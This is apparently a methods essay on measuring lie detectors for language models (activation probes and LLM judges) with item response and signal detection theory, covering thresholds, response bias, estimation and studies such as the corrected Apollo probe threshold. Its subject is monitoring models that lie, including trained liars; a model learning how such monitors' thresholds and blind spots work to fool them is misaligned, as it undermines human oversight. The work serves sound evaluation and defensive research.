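A pupil can sit any paper, but a probe normally works on only one subject model, because its weights belong to the activations at one layer of that model. Another model may have a different number of activations at that layer, and even if the number is the same, the 500th activation in one model has no reason to mean what the 500th means in the other. A judge reads text, so it can take transcripts from any model. The response matrix therefore has large gaps, as in this invented example:

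| Detector | Lie, model A | Honest twin, model A | Lie, model B | Honest twin, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for model A | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Probe for model B | – | – | 0 | 1 |
| Judge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probes have no items in common, so they can be compared only through the judge. If the judge gets 90% of model A's transcripts right and 70% of model B's, the fitted model estimates that B's transcripts are harder and gives B's probe more credit for each success. This is reasonable if the judge has the same ability on both sets. But if B's transcripts are harder only for judges, for example because B writes no chain of thought, B's probe gets too much credit. Using several different judges would make the comparison more reliable, though they may all do worse on B's transcripts for the same reason.

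A probe can read the activations of a second model as it processes the transcript, instead of those of the model that wrote it. Team JSR's *Aletheia's Quest white-box probe* reads layer 23 of Qwen3.5-9B, a separate trusted model, while that model processes the last tokens of the transcript. Because the probe never uses the activations of the model that may have lied, its row in the response matrix can be complete, which makes it more like a judge.

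A detector's name can also cover many test takers. In the work of Cooney and colleagues, "Apollo" refers to more than 40 classifiers made with the same recipe, one for each subject model or trained liar. An analyst can give each classifier its own short row, or use a single row for the recipe, which assumes that it works equally well everywhere. Their classifier based on unrelated questions also has gaps, because they could not train it on models whose reasoning they were unable to switch off. Those cells should be left blank rather than scored as wrong answers.

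Variants of the same detector can fill out a matrix that has few detectors, but they may well fail on the same transcripts. Cooney and colleagues trained three versions of their Did-You-Lie probe that differed only in whether the follow-up question was about lying, honesty or truthfulness. Their median balanced accuracies on prompted lies were 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79, though similar accuracies do not prove that the versions fail on the same transcripts.

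If three unrelated detectors catch a lie and one probe misses it, three out of four detectors are right and the lie looks fairly easy. If the matrix instead contains ten variants of that probe, and all of them miss the lie, only three out of 13 detectors are right and the lie looks hard, even though the extra variants add no new information about it.

The extra rows add little information, as a standard formula for clustered samples shows. If the errors of *n* detectors on an item have a correlation of *r*, the detectors are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones for estimating what share of detectors in general would get the item right. Ten variants with a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent detectors. During the contest, two EleutherAI researchers and their coding agents produced around 290 detector modules, more than the 250 responses per item that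 Livingston recommends for a two-parameter model. With a correlation of only 0.3, those modules would be equivalent to about three independent detectors. Real detectors come in families with different correlations, so the formula is only a rough guide, but the number of rows is clearly a poor measure of sample size.

### The threshold

The analyst needs a threshold to turn scores into ones and zeros. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates how well a detector tells the classes apart from how readily it raises an alarm. Let *H* be the share of lies that a detector flags, *F* the share of honest transcripts that it flags, and *z* the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. *Neural excitability and sensory input determine intensity perception*, a study of how people tell strong stimuli from weak ones, gives the usual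 formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

The separation d′ can be calculated from AUROC when the scores of both classes are normally distributed with equal spread. The bias *c* is zero when a detector's false positive rate equals its miss rate, and positive when its miss rate is higher.

Two hypothetical detectors each have d′ = 2. Their scores have a mean of 0 on honest transcripts and 2 on lies, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. One detector uses a threshold halfway between the means, and the other uses a threshold set so that only 1% of honest transcripts score above it.

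| | Neutral threshold | 1% false-positive threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Position of threshold | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| Lies caught | 84% | 37% |
| Honest transcripts passed | 84% | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Separation d′ | 2 | 2 |
| Bias c | 0 | 1.33 |

The two detectors are equally skilled, but a response matrix would not show this. The Rasch model ranks detectors that answer the same items by how many they get right, so the ranking of these two depends on the share of items that are lies. If half the items are lies, the neutral detector gets 84% right and the strict one 68%. If only a tenth are lies, the strict detector gets 93% right and ranks first. They tie when about 24% of the items are lies.

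The threshold also distorts the estimated difficulties. Lies and honest transcripts would have the same difficulty if every detector in the matrix were like the neutral one. If every detector were like the strict one, the log-odds of a correct answer would be about −0.5 on lies and 4.6 on honest transcripts. The threshold alone would then cause the Rasch model to place the lies about five units higher on the difficulty scale, which is a large gap.

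### Choosing a threshold

The neutral threshold in this example also maximises Youden's index, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F. Raising a threshold slightly makes the detector miss more lies but flag fewer honest transcripts, so both rates fall. They fall by the same amount where the two score distributions cross, which is halfway between the means if the distributions have equal spreads. The same threshold maximises balanced accuracy, because H − F is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

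Finding this threshold requires both labelled lies and labelled honest transcripts. These should be different transcripts from the test items, because on a small set there is usually some threshold that makes even a useless detector look better than chance. Choosing a new threshold for each dataset also hides how poorly a detector's threshold transfers from one dataset to another.

A threshold fixed at a 1% false-positive rate can be set using only honest transcripts and is closer to how a monitor would operate. But it is hard to estimate, because with 100 honest transcripts it depends on only the highest one or two scores. It also depends on which honest transcripts the analyst uses. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds of their probes on replies to ordinary instructions, and the share of flagged replies may be quite different when an honest model answers questions about its own secrets.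 They set the threshold for their judge by a rule of thumb. A matrix built from the probes' and judge's verdicts would therefore reflect differences between thresholding rules as well as between detectors.

A bad threshold can remove almost all the information from a detector's row. One of the contest's baseline methods, a Did-You-Lie probe, had an AUROC of 0.854 on the Qwen transcripts of the Iris validation set but a balanced accuracy of 0.500. Since the probe ranked transcripts well, a balanced accuracy of exactly one half almost certainly means that it flagged nearly everything or nearly nothing. If it flagged nothing, its row would have a 1 for every honest transcript and a 0 for every lie, the same as the row of a detector that labeled every transcript honest without using its contents.

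### An error in a published threshold

Mistakes in setting thresholds can also change a headline result. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the Apollo probe caught at least 96% of role-play lies. Correcting a threshold mistake lowered that figure to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the original figure only by setting the threshold as the released code did, which apparently differs from the method described in the paper. The paper's method sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary replies have an average token score above it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the 99th percentile of their scores.

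The procedures can give different thresholds because pooling gives long replies more weight. Suppose 97 honest replies have 100 tokens each, and every token scores 0.1. Three more honest replies have five tokens each, and every token scores 0.6 in the first, 0.7 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Only 15 of the 9,715 tokens score above 0.1, so the 99th percentile of the pool is 0.1, and all three short replies exceed it. Flagging only one reply in 100 would require a threshold of at least 0.7.

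Cooney and colleagues do not say whether short replies were the cause in the real data. But fewer lies scored above the corrected threshold, so it must have been higher than the original, which probably flagged more than 1% of the ordinary replies. If the scores for lies and honest replies were normally distributed with equal spread, a probe that catches 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate would have to flag about 12% of honest replies to catch 96% of lies.

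The correction left the probe's scores, and therefore its AUROC, unchanged. In a response matrix, however, the probe's answers on about 23 of every 100 lies in the role-play set would switch from right to wrong. Cooney and colleagues add that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned about unstable thresholds, since a small change such as reading a different layer could greatly alter the share of lies caught.

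### Response bias in people

People also set their threshold for suspicion rather high. *Accuracy of deception judgments*, an earlier meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo, reports that people classify 61% of true statements correctly but only 47% of lies, for an average of 54%. Treating these averages as one person's results gives a d′ of about 0.20 and a *c* of about 0.18. A judge with the same d′ but no bias would get 54% right on both kinds of statement, so the 14-point gap reflects a tendency to believe people and does not show that lies are intrinsically harder to classify.

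The study of more than 45,000 judgements found the same pattern. Differences between judges explained 12% of the variance in whether they called a message a lie, but less than 0.01% of the variance in whether they were right, so judges varied in suspicion but hardly at all in skill. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in whether judges were right. Of those 21 percentage points, 16.8 came from whether the message was true or false, as one would expect if most judges tended to believe the messages. A simple item response model fitted to such data would find large differences in difficulty, mostly between lies and truths.

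Lie detectors for language models probably differ more in skill than people do. But the human results show that a matrix can have clear differences between items even when most of the variation is in bias.

### Separating skill from bias

Signal detection measures such as d′ cannot correct the difficulty of a single item for response bias. Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory*, where the task is to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Each pair can produce a hit rate if the photographs show the same person or a false alarm rate if they do not, but d′ requires both, so it cannot be calculated for a single pair. The same is true of a transcript, which is either honest or a lie. But a detector is tested on both kinds of transcript, so an analyst can estimate its bias and account for it when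 estimating difficulty.

The simpler remedy is to fit separate scales for lies and for honest transcripts, so that each detector has one skill for catching lies and another for passing honest transcripts. The strict detector with d′ = 2 would be low on the lie scale and high on the honest scale, and the neutral one would be in between on both. Across many detectors, a negative correlation between the two scales would suggest that they differ mainly in their thresholds, and a positive one that they differ mainly in skill. However, each scale uses only some of the items, and neither is enough on its own to determine which detector separates the classes better.

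A joint model can estimate skill and bias together. One version gives the probability that detector *i* flags transcript *j* as

P(flag) = Φ(d′ᵢ xⱼ − cᵢ + sⱼ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *x* is ½ for a lie and −½ for an honest transcript, and *s* is how suspicious the transcript looks compared with others of its class. A high *s* makes a lie easy and an honest transcript hard. For an average lie (s = 0), the formula gives 84% for the neutral detector and 37% for the strict one, as before. For a less suspicious lie with s = −0.5, the figures are 69% and 20%. The two detectors have quite different success rates on this lie, but the same value of *s* accounts for both.

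An analyst can use the model to tell whether one lie is harder than another, but not whether lies in general are harder than honest transcripts. If every lie became more suspicious by some amount and every honest transcript less suspicious by the same amount, the probabilities would be the same as if all the detectors had become more skilled. To get a unique answer, the analyst has to set the average *s* to zero within each class, which removes any overall difference in *s* between the classes.

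A detector's scores can be higher on one dataset than on another, so a single threshold *c* may not be enough. Using a separate *c* for each dataset solves this, but the detector then gets credit for separating lies from honest replies even where its actual threshold would flag everything. That is fair if the aim is to find out which detectors carry a usable signal. A company about to deploy a monitor should instead treat the threshold as part of the detector and count the resulting errors.

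### Asking which transcript is the lie

Jeckeln and colleagues avoided the problem with a test in which people see three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and pick the odd one out. There is no "same" or "different" answer for a cautious person to prefer. To make the items hard, the researchers used a face recognition algorithm to find photographs of different people that looked alike and photographs of the same person that did not. The 197 students who took the 225-item test got 69% right on average, with individual scores from 37% to 89%. Guessing would get 33% right on average. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to the answers and found items at many levels of difficulty.

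The equivalent for lie detectors would be to pair each lie with its honest twin and count the detector as correct if it gives the lie the higher score. This requires no threshold. Both hypothetical detectors with d′ = 2 would be right on 92% of randomly matched pairs, which is their AUROC. Each pair also becomes one item, so the dependence between twins is no longer a problem. Bradley and Massof (2019), in *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses*, extend signal detection theory to analyse such data by estimating ability and item difficulty on an unobserved scale. They argue that this extension suits the task better than item response theory because it models the choice between alternatives explicitly.

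The method works only if each deceptive reply has an honest twin that differs from it in little besides honesty. If the lie is always the longer reply, a detector that measures length will score 100%. The method also doesn't measure false alarms, and real conversations don't include an honest twin to compare a reply with.

### Graded scores and "inconclusive" answers

A single threshold throws information away, since a lie that just misses it counts the same as a lie with the lowest possible score. The graded response model keeps several levels. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used it to study language models that rate the quality of texts and images. The probability of a score of at least *k* is

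P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

with a separate step βₖ for each level. In their study θ is the quality of the thing being rated, while α and the steps describe the judge. They also made small changes to each judge's prompt, adding typos, line breaks or synonyms, and gave each version its own α and steps while all versions shared the same θ for each text. This is a sensible way to use near-identical variants, because it treats them as repeated measurements by one judge.

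A model that measures lie detectors would need θ to be the detector's skill and the score to run from wrong to right. On a scale from 0 to 10, a 7 would count as 7 on a lie but as 3 on an honest transcript. This brings back response bias, because a judge that rarely scores above 5 will look poor on lies and good on honest transcripts. Graded scores therefore still need a bias term or separate scales. Choi and colleagues describe a related difficulty, where one judge may use all five points of a scale and another only the top three.

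Detectors also score on different scales. Cooney and colleagues' judge uses a scale of 0 to 10, one of the judge prompts used by Hopkins and colleagues uses a scale of 1 to 100, and a probe's total can be any number. One solution is to replace each score with the share of honest reference transcripts that score higher, and sort the results into bands, such as below 1%, 1–10%, 10–50% and above 50%. These bands keep more detail than a single threshold and include the 1% threshold as a boundary.

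Some detectors give no verdict, for example when a judge refuses to answer or returns something a program cannot parse. Forensic examiners have a formal category for this, "inconclusive". Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, fitted a Rasch model to an FBI study in which 169 fingerprint examiners each compared roughly 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Of the 17,121 responses, 4,907 were inconclusive. Treating these as missing data gave the widest spread of estimated proficiency. Harsher rules, such as counting them as wrong, generally raised the proficiency estimates, because the model then estimated that more of the items were difficult.

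Examiners with nearly the same raw score, between 94% and 96%, differed considerably in estimated proficiency and in how often they reached a conclusion. It is also doubtful that inconclusive answers are missing at random, since examiners presumably give them more often on hard pairs. Luby and colleagues therefore also fitted decision-tree models, which treat the examiner's work as a sequence of choices, such as whether a print is good enough to use and then whether the pair matches. These models estimate each examiner's tendency towards one decision or another rather than their proficiency. A lie detector that can abstain would similarly need one estimate of how readily it gives a verdict and another of how well it chooses that verdict.

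Even a definite verdict may change when the same item is judged again. In a follow-up that Luby and colleagues cite, 72 of the examiners saw 25 of their pairs again after seven months, and repeated 90% of their decisions on matching pairs and 85.9% on the others. A judge whose output involves random sampling can also give different verdicts on the same transcript, so it is worth running it several times on at least some transcripts before treating a single answer as its response.

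### Verdicts on individual transcripts

The Aletheia's Quest contest generated the data that a response matrix needs. Each entry produced a file with an index, a score and a yes-or-no decision for every transcript. EleutherAI published its best methods, a test collection of 6,168 transcripts, and AUROCs and balanced accuracies for each dataset and family of subject models, but its account does not include the decisions on individual transcripts. Cadenza Labs and its partners planned a report and required entrants to let them publish all submissions and code under an open licence, but they did not promise in the rules to publish the output files. Team JSR has released its probe and threshold, but not the outputs.

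An analyst could recreate the files by running the submitted code on the test datasets once both are public. The computing would be manageable, because the contest limited each detector to 30 minutes for a dataset of 400 transcripts. But only 19 teams submitted to the leaderboards, far fewer than the 150 responses per item that Livingston recommends for even the simplest model. Their detectors may also not be very independent, because the rules for detectors without access to the subject model's internals gave every team the same judge, Qwen 3.5 9B.

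## Estimating detector skill and item difficulty together

To fit an item response model to a response matrix, the analyst finds the skills and difficulties that make its ones and zeros most probable. The analyst has to estimate both at once, because hard lies are the ones that good detectors miss, and identifying good detectors requires knowing which lies are hard.

For any proposed set of values, the model gives each filled cell a probability, P for a right answer and 1 − P for a wrong one. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities, so blank cells don't affect it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) describes a common way to maximise it. The algorithm holds the item parameters fixed while it finds the best skill for each test taker, then holds the skills fixed while it finds the best parameters for each item,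 and repeats both steps until the values settle. In the two-parameter model, discrimination multiplies skill and both are unknown, so the algorithm can settle on values that don't maximise the likelihood. Running it from several starting points takes little extra compute and reduces this risk.

### Fixing the scale

The likelihood cannot determine the scale itself. Take any number *m* and any positive number *s*, and change all the values as follows:

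θ* = (θ − m)/s, b* = (b − m)/s, a* = s·a

Subtracting *m* from every *θ* and *b*, dividing the results by *s*, and multiplying every *a* by *s* leaves the product *a*(*θ* − *b*) and every predicted probability unchanged. For example, a detector with *θ* = 1 has an 88% chance of detecting a lie with *b* = −1 and *a* = 1. With *m* = −3 and *s* = 2, the values become *θ* = 2, *b* = 1 and *a* = 2, and the chance is still 88%. A negative *s* would give the best detectors the lowest skills, so most programs require discrimination to be positive. In the Rasch model every *a* is 1, so only the shift by *m* remains free.

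Analysts remove this freedom by convention. Many set the mean skill to 0 and the standard deviation of skill to 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, instead gives the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) sets the skill of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.

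The choice of zero point doesn't affect the ranking within a fit, but it matters when comparing two fits. If zero is the group's average skill, adding a few strong detectors lowers everyone else's estimated skill. For this reason, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) warns against comparing absolute levels between separately fitted groups. For lie detection, a judge with open weights and a published prompt would be a reasonable zero point, since any team could run it.

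### Two detectors tested on different lies

An invented example shows what a common scale can do and what it requires. All the items are lies, and both detectors use a threshold that flags 1% of honest transcripts, so differences in bias don't distort the comparison. Detector A catches 88% of a set of lies with difficulty −1. Detector B catches 60% of a set with difficulty 1. In the Rasch model, their skills are:

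θ(A) = −1 + ln(0.88/0.12) = 0.99

θ(B) = 1 + ln(0.60/0.40) = 1.41

The model predicts that B would catch 80% of lies with difficulty 0 and A would catch 73%, so B is the better detector despite its lower observed catch rate.

This conclusion depends entirely on the two-unit difference between the sets. Suppose two teams fit their data separately, and each sets the average difficulty of its own lies to zero. A's skill is then 1.99 and B's is 0.41, so A appears far ahead. B is better only if its lies are more than 1.59 units harder than A's, and neither team can tell from its own data whether they are.

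A detector tested on both sets can show how their difficulties compare. If detector C catches 80% of the lies in A's set and 35% of those in B's, its log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.62, so B's lies are about 2 units harder for C. The teams could also test both detectors on some of the same lies, called anchor items. If the anchors have an average difficulty of 1.2 in the first team's fit and −0.8 in the second's, adding 2 to every skill and difficulty in the second fit puts both fits on one scale. B's skill becomes 2.41, compared with 1.99 for A. In the two-parameter model, the unit of the scale is also arbitrary, so the teams would have to match the spread of the anchors' difficulties as well.

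The link has its own margin of error. The standard error of a log-odds is 1/√(nP(1 − P)), where *n* is the number of lies. With 100 lies in each set, the standard error is 0.31 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.33 for the gap measured through C. B's lead of 0.41 then has a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.4, which is too wide to tell which detector is better. With 1,000 lies in each set, the interval narrows to about 0.1 to 0.7. The calculation also assumes that the gap is the same for every detector, so it is safer to link the sets through several detectors of different types.

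Ho and colleagues used this kind of overlap to combine 38 capability benchmarks. Their 1,324 scores for 179 models fill about a fifth of the table. They dropped models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer because these do little to link the benchmarks. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) reports simulations in which plain averages misrank systems that skip different items of unequal difficulty, while item response theory recovers the true order. Its data outside language tasks were generated from the two-parameter model itself, so the result supports the estimation method but doesn't show that real data follow the model.

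A test taker that links two sets of items must also be run and scored the same way on both. Takayama and Shimizu linked two leaderboards for MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, using 22 models that appeared on both. One leaderboard recorded the probability that a model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. The models tended to get higher ability estimates from the right-or-wrong records. Much of the difference disappeared when they converted the probabilities into right and wrong answers. Two laboratories that run the same judge with different prompts or thresholds could find a similar false gap between their transcripts.

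### Marginal and Bayesian estimation

Estimating every skill and every difficulty as a separate unknown exaggerates the differences between detectors when there are few detectors. With two detectors in the Rasch model, for example, lies that both catch or both miss give no information about which is better. Suppose the better detector alone catches 50 lies and the worse one alone catches 30. The best-fitting difficulty for each of these 80 lies is halfway between the two skills, so if the skills differ by δ, the model gives the better detector log-odds of δ/2 of catching each one. It caught 50 of the 80, so the best fit has δ/2 = ln(50/30), or δ = 1.02.

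The correct calculation uses only the lies that exactly one detector judged correctly. Under the Rasch model, the odds that this was the better detector are e to the power δ, whatever the difficulty of the lie. This gives δ = ln(50/30) = 0.51, half the joint estimate. Collecting more lies would not remove the joint estimate's error, because every new lie adds another unknown difficulty. Adding detectors does reduce the error. A common rule of thumb is that the joint estimate is too large by a factor of *n*/(*n* − 1) for *n* detectors, or about 8% for 14.

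Marginal maximum likelihood reduces the number of separate unknowns by assuming that skills come from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averaging over each detector's possible skills instead of estimating a single value. Suppose a detector's skill is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and it catches a lie with difficulty 0. Detectors at those three skills would catch this lie 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. Multiplying each probability by the matching catch rate, then rescaling so that the results sum to 1, gives new probabilities of 0.13, 0.50 and 0.37. The algorithm does this for every detector using all of that detector's answers, refits each item's curve with the resulting weights, and repeats. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated their item parameters by marginal maximum likelihood, then held them fixed and took the most probable skill for each model.

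Exams have many pupils and few questions, so averaging over the pupils removes most of the unknowns. In lie detection, most of the unknowns are item difficulties, because there are thousands of transcripts and only a handful of detectors. It therefore makes sense to give the difficulties a distribution, as well as the skills. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch for AI benchmarks in general, and adds that the skills of AI systems may be skewed or clustered, which a normal distribution fits badly.

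A Bayesian fit uses priors, which state how plausible different values are before any answers come in, and produces a range of plausible values for each skill and difficulty. Priors also keep the estimates finite. If every detector catches a lie, the likelihood keeps rising as the lie's estimated difficulty falls. If the more skilled detectors all catch a lie and the less skilled all miss it, the likelihood keeps rising as the lie's estimated discrimination grows. With four detectors, there are 16 possible patterns of right and wrong answers to an item. Two are all right or all wrong and three are perfect splits by skill, so five have no finite estimate without a prior. These five are also the patterns we would expect most often if the model were true.

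### Choosing between the models

An extra parameter for each item always improves the fit to the answers used in fitting, even if it only captures noise. Researchers can compare models more fairly by hiding part of the response matrix, fitting each model to the rest, and comparing the predictions for the hidden cells. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. Suppose the Rasch model gives a detector a 70% chance of catching a lie and the two-parameter model gives it 90%. If the detector catches the lie, the penalties are 0.36 for the Rasch model and 0.11 for the two-parameter model. If it misses, they are 1.20 and 2.30, so the two-parameter model gets a much larger penalty for being confident and wrong.

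Hiding scattered cells of the matrix tests whether the model can predict missing answers for detectors and transcripts it has already seen. Hiding whole detectors tests whether the item parameters carry over to a new detector, which matters more for a set of transcripts that others will reuse. If the matrix includes both a lie and its honest twin, the analyst should hide them together, since a detector's answer to one may reveal its answer to the other.

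Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the number of ability dimensions by comparing predictions for held-out models. To choose between one-, two- and three-parameter models, they used criteria that penalise each added parameter. The two-parameter model scored better than the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks under the more lenient criterion, but the Rasch model scored better on seven under the stricter one. They discounted the stricter criterion's result because item discriminations clearly varied. That is reasonable with about 170 tested models, but data from a dozen detectors might well support only the Rasch model.

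A compromise is a two-parameter model with a prior that pulls all discriminations towards a common value, so it behaves almost like the Rasch model when answers are scarce. Another check is to split the detectors into halves and refit the model to each, though with 14 detectors each half would have only seven. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports strong agreement between such halves for two- and three-parameter models of language-model benchmarks.

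The guessing term has little effect when all the items are lies and the false-positive rate is 1%. A detector that flags transcripts at random at that rate would catch 1% of the lies, so the analyst can fix the floor *c* at about 0.01 or leave it out. When a detector chooses between a lie and its honest counterpart, a random choice is right half the time, so the natural floor is 0.5.

### Fourteen detectors and 32,000 texts

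The closest precedent for lie detection is a study of AI-written text detectors, *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory*, by Yanbin Zhao and colleagues. They collected 16,000 human-written texts, with 4,000 each of scientific abstracts, short stories, news articles and customer reviews. They then gave the first 30 words of each text to one of four language models to continue, which produced 16,000 matching machine-written texts.

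They ran 14 detectors on all 32,000 texts. Eleven use statistics such as the probability a language model assigns to each word, and three are trained classifiers. None did well, with accuracy ranging from 0.505 to 0.656 and AUROC from 0.421 to 0.742.

Zhao and colleagues then fitted a version of the two-parameter model in which every detector has several skills and every text has a discrimination and a location for each skill. For each skill, the model multiplies the gap between the detector's skill and the text's location by the text's discrimination, then sums the products. The researchers used held-out answers to choose among 2, 3, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and settled on five. The candidates did not include a single dimension, so the study cannot show whether one scale would have been enough.

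All 14 detectors had their largest skill on the same dimension, which the researchers interpret as general ability. But this skill is only weakly related to accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.17 across the detectors, calculated from the published tables. DetectGPT, for example, had the highest AUROC and the third-highest accuracy, but the lowest skill on this dimension (0.49, compared with 2.00 for Fast-DetectGPT).

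The same skill estimate correlates at 0.87 with the F1 score, which combines the share of machine-written texts caught with the share of flags that are correct. A detector can raise its F1 by flagging freely. Flagging every text in this balanced set would give an F1 of 0.667, and one trained classifier had an F1 of 0.665 with near-chance accuracy of 0.505. The main dimension may therefore reflect a tendency to flag at least as much as skill.

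The researchers also fitted the model to each type of text separately. For the scientific abstracts, the dimension on which detectors differed most had a correlation of −0.90 with AUROC, so better detectors tended to have lower values. This can happen because the model allows negative discriminations, which makes the direction of each dimension arbitrary.

Zhao and colleagues also used the item parameters to choose a subset of the texts, grouping them into 12 clusters and keeping the 174 texts nearest each centre. This subset of 2,088 texts, 6.5% of the total, largely preserved the pattern of differences in accuracy, though several detectors scored higher on it than on the full set. However, it would be hard to do better than a random sample of the same size, which would give a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points for a detector's accuracy, compared with the 15 points between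 the best and worst detectors. Zhao and colleagues also chose and checked the subset with the same 14 detectors, and they leave open whether it would work for new ones.

### What a small group of detectors can support

Zhao and colleagues estimated ten parameters for each text from 14 answers, each scored right or wrong. Because the model uses only the discrimination-weighted sum of the five locations, the answers can determine only one number about location, and the prior determines the other four. The same group's follow-up, *FIBER*, treats the item parameters as summaries shaped by the priors rather than as uniquely determined properties of the texts, which seems right.

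Even one difficulty per item is hard to pin down. If the skills were known exactly, an answer to a Rasch item would carry at most 0.25 units of information, so the standard error of the item's difficulty could not be smaller than 2/√*n* for *n* detectors. The smallest possible values are:

| Detectors | Standard error of one item's difficulty |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.53 |
| 150 | 0.16 |
| 250 | 0.13 |

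With 14 detectors, the 95% interval for a single item's difficulty is more than two units wide, as large as the gap between A's and B's lies in the invented example. Adding texts does not narrow this interval. In Takayama and Shimizu's simulations, errors in item parameters shrank with the square root of the number of test takers, while errors in ability shrank with the square root of the number of items. A study with many transcripts but few detectors can therefore estimate the detectors' skill quite precisely, but not the difficulty of each transcript.

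The figures in the table are also based on the assumption that the detectors fail independently. Several of Zhao and colleagues' detectors use closely related statistics from the same scoring model, GPT-Neo-2.7B, so the real errors are probably larger.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports stable difficulty estimates from only 12 models with a wide range of capabilities. It uses the one-parameter IRT model and records each model's success rate on each item, which can carry more information than a single right or wrong answer. It aims to describe how difficulty is distributed over a benchmark, and errors in the estimates for individual items matter less for that than for deciding whether a particular transcript is hard.

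Lie detection studies could also benefit from recording answers as probabilities instead of as right or wrong. Takayama and Shimizu simulated 100 test takers who gave right-or-wrong answers, and found that adding 50 who gave probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 who gave right-or-wrong answers. They assumed that the probabilities had the same average as the right-or-wrong answers but less noise. A probe's raw score may not meet these assumptions, so the analyst would first have to convert it into a well-calibrated probability of a correct verdict. Running the same judge many times reduces the noise in its row but doesn't add another judge to the data.

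A small number of detectors is more useful for comparing groups of lies than for measuring the difficulty of individual lies. Averaging over 500 prompted lies and 500 trained ones removes most of the noise in the individual difficulties, so the estimated difference between the groups can be quite precise for the detectors tested. Whether other detectors would show the same difference still depends on how many detectors were tested and how much they differed.

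### Skill estimates near a perfect score

Researchers sometimes present item response theory as a way to distinguish between models that all score near the top of a benchmark. The main example in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 1,000 hostile prompts from Anthropic's red-teaming work. The researchers took the results of 77 language models on these prompts from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Of these models, 67 responded safely to more than 95% of the prompts. The two-parameter item response model gave those 67 skill estimates from 1.19 to 6.06, and it placed models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 almost five units apart.

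Some of this spread comes from converting the raw scores to log-odds, which turns 0.957 and 0.999 into 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. The rest depends on which prompts each model failed. According to *Position* (2025), an argument for basing AI evaluation on an explicit theory of capability, two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if their errors fall on items with different discriminations. Near the ceiling, the estimates therefore depend heavily on a few answers. A model with a score of 0.999 failed one prompt in 1,000, and that prompt's discrimination may itself be estimated from a handful of failures.

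The prior matters most for the same models. The next table shows this for an invented test of 1,000 Rasch items, all with difficulty −2. It gives the estimated skill under a normal prior with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 or 2, and without a prior. The last column is an exact 95% interval based on the answers alone.

| Items passed | Prior SD 1 | Prior SD 2 | No prior | Interval from answers alone |
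|---|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
| 997 | 3.09 | 3.55 | 3.81 | 2.7 to 5.4 |
| 999 | 3.42 | 4.19 | 4.91 | 3.2 to 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 4.74 | infinite | 3.6 upwards |

The first model's raw score is near the ceiling, but it is clearly weaker than the others: it failed 43 times, and none of them failed more than three times. The order of the other three is much less certain. The models that scored 997 and 999 made four errors between them, and if chance alone decided which model made each error, a split at least as uneven as three to one would occur more than half the time. The data give only a lower limit on the skill of the model with a perfect score, and the prior alone determines whether the estimate is 3.62 or 4.74.

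Spagliardi and colleagues used a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 for both skills and difficulties. Under that prior, about 12% of models should have a skill above 1.19, but at least 87% of their skill estimates are at or above it. Nearly every model passed nearly every prompt, which requires a large gap between skills and difficulties that both priors make less likely. The exact position of the top models depends on how much of that gap the two priors assign to high skill and how much to low difficulty.

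In the study, predicted pass rates for individual prompts closely matched the observed ones, with a typical error below 0.01 on this benchmark. This is weak evidence for the skill estimates, because the model can adjust each prompt's difficulty separately until its pass rate fits. The skill estimates and the raw scores also had rank correlations of at least 0.97 on all six benchmarks, so the method mostly kept the existing ranking and changed the gaps between scores.

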